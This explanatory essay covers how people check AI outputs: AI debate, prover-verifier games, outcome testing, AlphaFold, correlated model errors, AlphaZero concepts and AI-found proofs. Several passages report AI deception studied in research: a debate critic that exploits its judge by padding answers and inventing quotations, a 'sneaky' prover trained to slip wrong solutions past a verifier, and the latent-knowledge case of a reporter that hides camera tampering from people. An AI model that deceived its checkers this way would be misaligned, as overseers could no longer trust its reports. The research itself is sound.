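The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every debate by writing more and more until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words or fewer. The limit solved that problem, but it leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Against a judge they had deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more reliable. They think debaters will learn to fool the judge by default unless the rules prevent it.

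### Training solutions to be easy to check

A single model can also learn to write for a weaker checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned to spot misleading solutions by training on the sneaky prover's attempts.

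As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only the small verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training therefore also made errors harder to see, and a person who receives a solution may not know which prover wrote it.

Making a model write for a weak checker can also make it less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce this effect by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem by any method, and the other translates the solution into a form the checker can verify, without changing the answer.

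### Vague premises and unshared concepts

Freivalds's test and Shamir's theorem apply only to claims that can be stated exactly. Debate can tolerate some vagueness if the argument has enough independent support. For example, people may disagree about whether a few of the 66 papers support the method, but that will not change the majority. A chain of vague steps is much weaker. If an argument needs ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

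Even for stable arguments, the theorems about debate assume that the human judge's answers are correct. They therefore guarantee agreement with human judgement, which matches the truth only where people judge the final questions correctly. A debater has good reason to expose an unstated premise that the judge would reject, but little to gain from challenging a false premise that the judge firmly believes.

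Concepts that the judge lacks are a more serious obstacle. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident about many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step. Without the expert's concepts, an argument can become so long that even the expert could not find an error in it. The expert may also trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of cases, and a debate cannot break that experience down into simple steps. None of these protocols guarantees a correct verdict when the last question still contains a concept the judge doesn't understand.

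The questioning used for the two graphs still works in a limited way. Suppose a system claims that two sets of X-rays differ in a way no doctor can see. A doctor can mix new X-rays from both sources, hide where they came from, and ask the system to sort them. If it keeps sorting them correctly, the sets do differ in some way it can detect. The doctor would still not know whether the difference was in the patients' lungs or in the hospitals' machines.

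## How can claims about the world be checked when the reasoning is opaque?

A forecast of rain or a diagnosis of pneumonia can't be proved like a theorem, but people can often check it by waiting to see what happens or by taking a measurement, without knowing how the system reached it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want developers to rely more on such checks. They would rather have experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes than have a second program explain them afterwards.

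### Three hundred cases without an error

If a system makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 right, and a higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely.

If n cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With an error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Thirty cases without an error therefore give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. One error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

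The cases have to be independent, so 300 photographs of the same ten patients would be much weaker evidence. Testers also have to report every attempt. If a developer tries 20 versions of a system, each with an error rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets all 300 cases right by luck.

### What a clean record leaves out

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the test, so the X-ray program that relied on the hospital could have passed a long test and still failed at a new hospital. Someone has to know which differences between cases matter, such as the make of the scanner or the age of the patients.

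Testing for rare disasters takes impractically long. To show with 95% confidence that a fault causes fewer than one crash in a million flights, testers would need about three million flights without a crash. The rule also counts every error equally, although misreading a street sign is usually less serious than missing a pedestrian.

Predictions cannot always be checked against outcomes, because some outcomes come too late to help and others are never observed. If a system predicts which patients will have a heart attack within ten years, its developers will probably have replaced it before the results are in. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records show only the mistakes it made by lending.

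### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is another philosophical approach to justifying trust in an opaque process. According to this view, a person is right to hold a belief if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is more likely to be followed by another good cup than a lucky one from a bad machine.

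Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek also require scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they suggest four sources:

- Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
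- Robustness analysis tests whether different models give the same result.
- Past successes and failures show which programming techniques work.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions are sensible and the results plausible.

Only validation checks outcomes. Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. The simulations gave very similar times for the epidemic's peak, but the second showed 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. This gave scientists more reason to trust the estimates of timing than those of size.

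In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted people from others. Given one photograph from each group, the network had a 95.4% chance of giving the higher score to the convicted or wanted person (an AUC of 0.954), compared with 50% for guessing. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the network had found a real difference between criminals' faces and other people's.

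Durán replies that the network had no connection to what is known about crime, which depends on laws, poverty and much else that a face does not show. Shuffling the labels rules out the possibility that the network could do well on any set of labels, but it does not show what pattern the network found. The photographs of the two groups came from different sources, so some of the difference may have been in the pictures rather than the people. Even a perfect score would only show that the network could recognise people whom the police or courts had already picked out.

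### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, objected that a single terrible error can destroy trust in a process even if it hardly changes the average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed because the value for horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software's 16-bit format could hold. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

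Durán first asks whether such an error was a random accident. If it happens again when people rerun the program under the same conditions, it is almost certainly systematic, and they should look for the reason for trust that failed. That reason may hold only under certain conditions, as when a face recognition system works well until people start wearing masks. It may also be the wrong kind of reason, like the accuracy of the face classifier, or something may be missing. A program called NarxCare flagged a woman as a likely drug abuser because nobody had allowed for her pets' prescriptions being listed under her name.

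This advice is good after a disaster, but the engineers had to decide before the launch. Durán notes that a formal check of the software would have found the fault. Such a check requires knowing what the program does with its numbers, and people do not know this for most trained networks. Computational reliabilism therefore works least well for systems that are both opaque and dangerous.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that the required level of reliability should rise with the stakes. They also point out that whether an output leads to reliable beliefs depends on the user. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again.

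### What shows that the check is reliable?

Each reason for trusting a system depends on some other process being reliable. If a simulation uses random numbers, for example, its results can be trusted only if the program that generates the numbers is reliable too. Durán and Formanek accept that people must be able to defend each step in this chain of reasons, but say they themselves cannot answer where the chain ends.

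Many outcome checks end in an ordinary observation, such as looking at the street to see whether the forecast rain fell. But if the outcome is a judgment by another opaque system, such as a language model that marks the first system's answers, people face the same problem as with a proof checker that nobody can read.

Even when a system has a good record, we still need to understand something about it. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists among the main difficulties for the theory that a system's internal features are indispensable. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test systems on behalf of users, and they think certifiers need a description of a system's main parts, how these work together and which problems the developers expect. This is far less than a full account of the reasoning, but certifiers can use it to choose which unusual cases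 to test.

### Networks that only suggest ideas

Scientists can avoid much of this problem by using an opaque system only to find ideas. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm in this case, because the ideas still have to pass the usual tests.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from its algebra, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed. They then worked out which measurements affected the prediction most and narrowed the search to three. From these they guessed a formula, found knots for which it failed, corrected it and proved the new version. The proof does not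 rely on the network, so the network's errors and opacity do not affect the theorem.

In the other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It had an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory had 0.583. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. These measures gave geophysicists a starting point for a better theory, which they could test without relying on the network. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. This supports Duede's point that the network was useful as a clue and that researchers didn't need to keep using it.

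The argument covers only ideas that people go on to test. A researcher who follows a network's suggestions may drop a promising line of work because the network wrongly gave it a low score. Many users also want the prediction itself. Duede gives protein folding as an example of research where the network's output is the finding.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins fold into a shape that largely determines what they do. Finding the shape by experiment, for example with X-rays, can take months or years. AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

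Biologists check predictions of protein structure in a regular contest called CASP. Teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can have trained a system on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångström along the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. The assessors of the 2024 contest reported that predictors had not missed the overall fold of any single protein domain (a section that folds on its own).

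The details of AlphaFold 2's predictions are less reliable. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with experimental data. Even the highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of experimental structures, and around 10% of them had errors serious enough to mislead someone designing a drug. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. It placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position in about 76% of 428 test cases.

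AlphaFold 3 also brought a new kind of error. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, but the system sometimes gives them a neat, compact one. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, explains how its developers dealt with these inventions, which researchers call hallucinations. They trained the system partly on predictions from an older model that draws such regions as loose loops. This made hallucinations much rarer but did not stop them, so the developers added two further safeguards:

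1. The system produces many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures with more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because shapeless regions tend to be loose.
2. A part of the network that learned to predict errors gives each area of the winning structure a confidence score. The developers tested whether low scores picked out shapeless regions in proteins that were not in the training data.

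Rathkopf concludes that biologists can rely on the whole procedure even though the part that generates structures keeps making mistakes. The procedure works because people already knew a lot about proteins, including that atoms cannot overlap and that regions without a fixed shape are flexible. In a field without such knowledge, people could not have built the same filters.

These safeguards matter because most predictions will never be tested by experiment. AlphaFold's public database has more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters have published about a quarter of a million. A biologist can use the tests to estimate roughly how often high-confidence predictions are wrong, but not whether a particular prediction is. If a drug project depends on that structure, the team can still check it by experiment.

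### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors had looked at photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for more than a century without noticing a way to tell men's from women's. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could do it with an AUC of 0.97. They had trained it on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. Nobody could follow its reasoning, but its answers were easy to check because the patients' records gave their sex.

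The accuracy depended on the eyes tested. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained another network on 84,743 photographs from a British research database. It was right 86.5% of the time on other photographs from that database, but only 78.6% of the time on 252 from an eye hospital. Within the hospital set, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision. A test on the database alone would have overstated the network's accuracy at the hospital. The lower accuracy on diseased eyes was also a clue that the network used something in or near the fovea.

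Parsa Delavari and colleagues looked for such clues in 2023, much as Duede recommends. They trained their own network, studied images that highlighted the areas affecting its answers, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. With 14 guesses and the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass by luck, so they tested all 14 on new photographs. Nine passed, and five of those passed again on another set. For example, men's eyes had, on average, longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic nerve.

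They then taught these differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than people with no medical background. Afterwards they improved significantly. The experiment showed that people could learn to see some of what separates the two groups, but the network may have relied on other patterns that happen to occur with the five differences.

### When several systems agree

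If nobody can check an outcome, people can ask several AI systems, but how much they should trust a shared answer depends on how independent the systems' errors are. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so a shared answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if each is wrong 70% of the time when the other is wrong, both are wrong on 7% of questions and both are right on 87%. A shared answer is then wrong about 7.4% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of one system.

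Language models seem to be closer to the second case. They learn from much of the same text on the internet, so a mistake that is common there can reach all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one collection of results, every pair of models exceeded the 12.7% rate expected by chance. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore make a panel less independent.

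*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been resolved. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). If n forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between each pair's errors is r, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For three models with r = 0.78, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts.

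Shared training data explains only part of this figure. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they learned from different sources. The study suggests that the models' similar designs and similar training on human feedback may also contribute. Whatever the cause, agreement from a second or third model adds little reason to believe a shared forecast.

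*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula above, nine judges would be equivalent to two independent ones if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44. Disagreement is still useful, because if two models contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a person knows which answers to check.

The same problem can arise inside a single system. Rathkopf describes SEEDS, a weather model that typically generates 512 possible forecasts at a time. Some may be physically impossible, such as those that combine a temperature and an air pressure that cannot occur together. A few bad forecasts hardly affect the overall result unless their errors are all in the same direction. The developers still had to compare the share of forecasts that showed rain against real weather to find out whether it was a good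 guide to the chance of rain.

### How far outcome checks reach

Outcomes are most informative about claims near the top of this table and least informative about those at the bottom:

| Kind of claim | Example | What people can learn from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar claims with quick results | Rain tomorrow | A good estimate of the error rate in similar conditions |
| Single claims that an experiment can test | The shape of one protein | Whether that claim is right, at some cost |
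| Many similar claims with slow results | A heart attack within ten years | The error rate of a system that may no longer be in use |
| Claims about what would have happened | Whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Very little, unless the bank lends to some such applicants as a test |
| Claims that a disaster is very unlikely | The safety of a new rocket | Very little until a failure |
| Single claims about the distant future | The effects of a policy in 2100 | Nothing in time to act |

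Claims that are hard to check can become easier to check. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes laboratories in which AI systems control robots that carry out experiments, which could make it cheaper to test single claims in chemistry or biology. People can also check a long-range forecast by asking what it predicts for earlier dates. A model of a policy's effects in 2100 should imply something about 2030, and if it is badly wrong about 2030, there is less reason to believe the rest. Being right about 2030 is weaker evidence, because conditions in 2100 may be unlike any in which the model's predictions have been checked.

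## Can people come to understand what such a system has found?

Eye doctors got better at telling men's retinas from women's by learning from a neural network that could already do it, but nobody knows whether they used the same features as the network. Chess gives researchers a better test because they can look for an idea inside a program that plays better than any person, then see whether strong players can use it. Mathematicians face a similar task in understanding proofs that AI systems have found and computers have checked.

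### Chess ideas that people do not have

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the numbers inside the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

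They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. Each layer turns a chess position into a list of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers they searched. A concept is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step, and favoured weights that were mostly zero. Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. Two positions on the preferred line are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and two on a worse line are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give the preferred line scores of 5 and 6 and the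 worse line scores of 1 and 2, so the second number is enough to separate them. The researchers reversed the comparison for plans that work by preventing something.

This method produces many candidates, but most are familiar or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where a strong and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since such disagreement suggests that the idea behind the move is hard to learn. They then applied two filters.

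The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether each could be taught to another program. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. For concepts that passed, this short training brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

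The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and calculated how many independent directions each set of positions covered. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately than the directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept that passed the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some player may still have thought of it.

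### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

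| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

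Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It included only four players, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The players may also have learned just to look for strange moves, which would help with any puzzle from AlphaZero. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions could have tested this, but the study did not have one.

Even if the players did learn the concepts, nobody has put them into words. Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. They linked the concept behind the queen sacrifice to familiar ideas such as gaining space, but these links do not define it. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use an idea that neither they nor the researchers can state, which is enough to win a game of chess but would not be enough for a proof.

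Some of what chess networks learn may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. The lower accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to detect there, but not what the network uses instead.

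### Asking a system what it knows

People could learn from an AI system much more easily by asking it what it has found, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers might be misleading. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use the predictions to choose actions that lead to good results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. To predict the picture correctly, the model may have to work out that someone has tampered with the camera, but the picture would look fine. Latent knowledge is information, such as the fact that the camera was tampered with, that a system uses but does not report.

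An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the model's internal numbers and answers questions about the scene. During training, people mark its answers right or wrong. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A translator finds out what the model has worked out about the scene and puts it into words.
- A simulator works out what a person looking at the cameras would believe, and gives that as its answer.

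Suppose people mark 10,000 answers and the cameras fool them in 50 cases. The translator answers truthfully every time, so 50 of its answers are marked wrong. The simulator gets a perfect score, so training favours it. If people use only the cases where they are certainly right, both reporters get perfect scores. Training then does not favour the translator, and people may end up with whichever reporter is easier for the network to learn. The two would give different answers only when the cameras fooled people, who would not then know that anything was wrong.

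*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A translator, which reports what the AI knows, has to learn this mapping, while a simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, needs only a good model of people. The mapping may be hard to learn if the AI does not divide the world into the things people ask about.

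Researchers still have no generally accepted solution. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced another approach, which needs no human labels. It looks for a direction inside a language model along which a statement and its denial get opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. But people who believe a statement usually reject its denial too, so the direction could instead represent what people would say, which is the same answer the simulator gives.

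The chess researchers did not have this problem because they had an independent standard. They could see which moves AlphaZero preferred, and AlphaZero wins its games. Mathematicians have an even better standard when a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a proof, because they can assume the theorem is true and concentrate on finding out why.

### From the first proof to the right one

In Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

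1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Other people or machines verify that it is correct.
3. Someone writes an exposition that other mathematicians can follow.
4. The community digests the result, which means that mathematicians come to accept it and use its ideas in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it with related results and replace the first proof with the right one. Tao calls this canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable stage.

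AI systems have sped up the first two stages much more than the others. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can explain or absorb them. AI systems can also explain proofs, but Tao finds that they often say too much about trivial points and too little about the new ideas.

Very polished writing can also be hard to learn from, however pleasant it is to read, if it makes every step look equally easy. Human authors often leave traces of the steps they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. Tao recalls struggling with Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, and coming to understand how Bourgain thought by working through them.

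### Results that people could rework

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that take a point, such as (x, y, z), and calculate new coordinates using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point, and is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. If the determinant is not zero, people can work back from the output to the input near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether people can always work back if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

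The new map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse and the conjecture is false. To check this, a mathematician only has to multiply out the determinant and put the three points into the formulas. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Lean had confirmed the result by the next morning in London. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, agreed that people could check it but said "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

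Buzzard gave Roytburg an example of such a story. If someone says that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard knows without calculating that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. A calculator would also show the error, but the rule about odd numbers explains it and applies to every pair of odd numbers. For Buzzard, people understand a result when it fits in their heads so well that they could work it out again from the idea.

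Tao soon posted a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog. He disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI system, and Weinreich (2026) objects to this in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*. Weinreich compares it to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees either one win or two draws. Nobody would think the novice had understood the games. Weinreich also argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, so they will lose understanding if machines do the writing.

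The comparison suggests what to test for, but it does not settle whether Tao or Tao's readers understood the counterexample. If one of the grandmasters left, the novice could not choose the next move, and the lack of understanding would be clear. A reader who got an explanation from a machine might still build a second counterexample or say why the same trick fails elsewhere, just as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves went on to solve new puzzles. Students learn most of their mathematics from other people's explanations, and they too show understanding by solving new problems.

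Several mathematicians reworked an AI result about the zeta function within about two months. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had raised the share of relevant zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two of the company's mathematicians, studied Claude's paper and restated the proof concisely for experts. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of the two-thirds bound by Lamzouri from September, and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the figure to 67.35%. Improving a result usually requires knowing which parts of the argument it depends on, so an improvement is better evidence of understanding than a successful check. Claude's proof combined known results from a small area of research, which probably helped experts understand it quickly.

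An argument can take a long time to understand even when it is short enough to read. According to Kakaes, in *Transformation*, Alpöge announced on 23 August that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is roughly a consistent way to label its points with triplets of complex numbers. Mathematicians had looked for one since 1947. The paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid said it was so poorly written that it would take a while to check. Philip Engel wrote a clearer account and did the calculations he needed to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a formal proof of a version of the statement, which made people more confident that it was true. Abouzaid said the work of understanding Alpöge's proof and connecting it to the formal one had only just begun.

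People can also start from the formal proof. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how AI systems solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean in early 2026, and how the mathematician Sothanaphan then translated the code into an ordinary proof that people could read.

### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

Nobody has come to understand the whole of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had versions in ordinary prose, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Days after computers confirmed the proof, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

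Mathematicians understand in outline how the zeros of the zeta function affect the number of primes. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the difference between the actual and expected number of primes up to x. If a zero has real part b, its wave grows roughly as x^b. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million, while x^0.6 is about 16 million. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would therefore cause much larger swings than the Riemann hypothesis allows.

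Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. The arithmetic part constructs certain sums over primes and shows that, over long stretches of numbers, they never rise much above x^0.5. This is only a ceiling, and the sums may fall as low as they like.
2. The analytic part shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push such a sum through the ceiling. No such zero can exist.
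3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third parts use well-understood methods. The hard part is proving the ceiling. The proof does this partly with chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

The readable accounts that followed leave much the same gap. Rubinstein published a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that derives the hypothesis from the ceiling. It reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements, which it leaves unproved. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Rubinstein's work and the shortened Lean proof. According to its abstract, it does not derive the arithmetic bound either. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account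 by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, that specifies the steps it takes on trust.

By early December 2026, people could explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but there was no full readable explanation of why the ceiling holds. The accounts are still useful because a number theorist can learn from them which part to study. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The work has at least begun quickly, with Rubinstein's first version coming out a day after the proof and Holtz's paper eleven days after that. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that a real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup. If so, a good explanation may need new definitions, as in Tao's last stage, and not only a shorter version of the existing argument.

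### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the missing explanation is a reason to doubt whether the Lean files are what mathematicians want from a proof. Mathematicians value proofs because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can in principle check the whole argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have been able to do this because they are intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas and pass them on to one another. For most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they understood the ideas that make it true.

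Many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede think that the large number of formal proofs from AI systems may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. Duede and Davey argued earlier that someone who understands a proof checker can know that a theorem is true without reading its proof. The two views are compatible, because a mathematician could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still lack an argument whose ideas can be taught, discussed or used on another problem.

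The mathematician William Thurston defended a similar view in 1994, in reply to a proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that journals clearly separate speculative results from rigorous ones. As Fukui recounts, Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that mathematics does not get its reliability mainly from formal checking. In a passage that Tao quotes, Thurston says mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by how many theorems they produce. By that standard, the Riemann proof had achieved little when it appeared.

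The reply is that correctness and insight are both valuable, but a proof can provide one without the other. Fukui argues that machines have now separated two jobs that refereeing used to combine, since a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof but people still have to work out why the theorem is true.

People can discuss the ideas in a proof even when the proof fails, as another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis shows. On the day that Alpöge released his files, which proved the hypothesis but gave readers almost nothing to discuss, a 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo appeared. It was written without AI, in ordinary mathematical prose that people could read and discuss. About ninety volunteers and their AI agents translated it into Lean and, as McBurnett reports, found 293 statements that were false as printed. The proof failed because the whole argument depended on a step equivalent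 to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians also relied on proofs that no one person had mastered. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee read it all. Moradifam expects people to use more and more results like this as tools, without understanding the whole argument. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that each of those articles had an author who understood it, so the ideas could be shared piece by piece. Nobody had understood the main estimate in the Riemann proof in this way when it passed computer verification.

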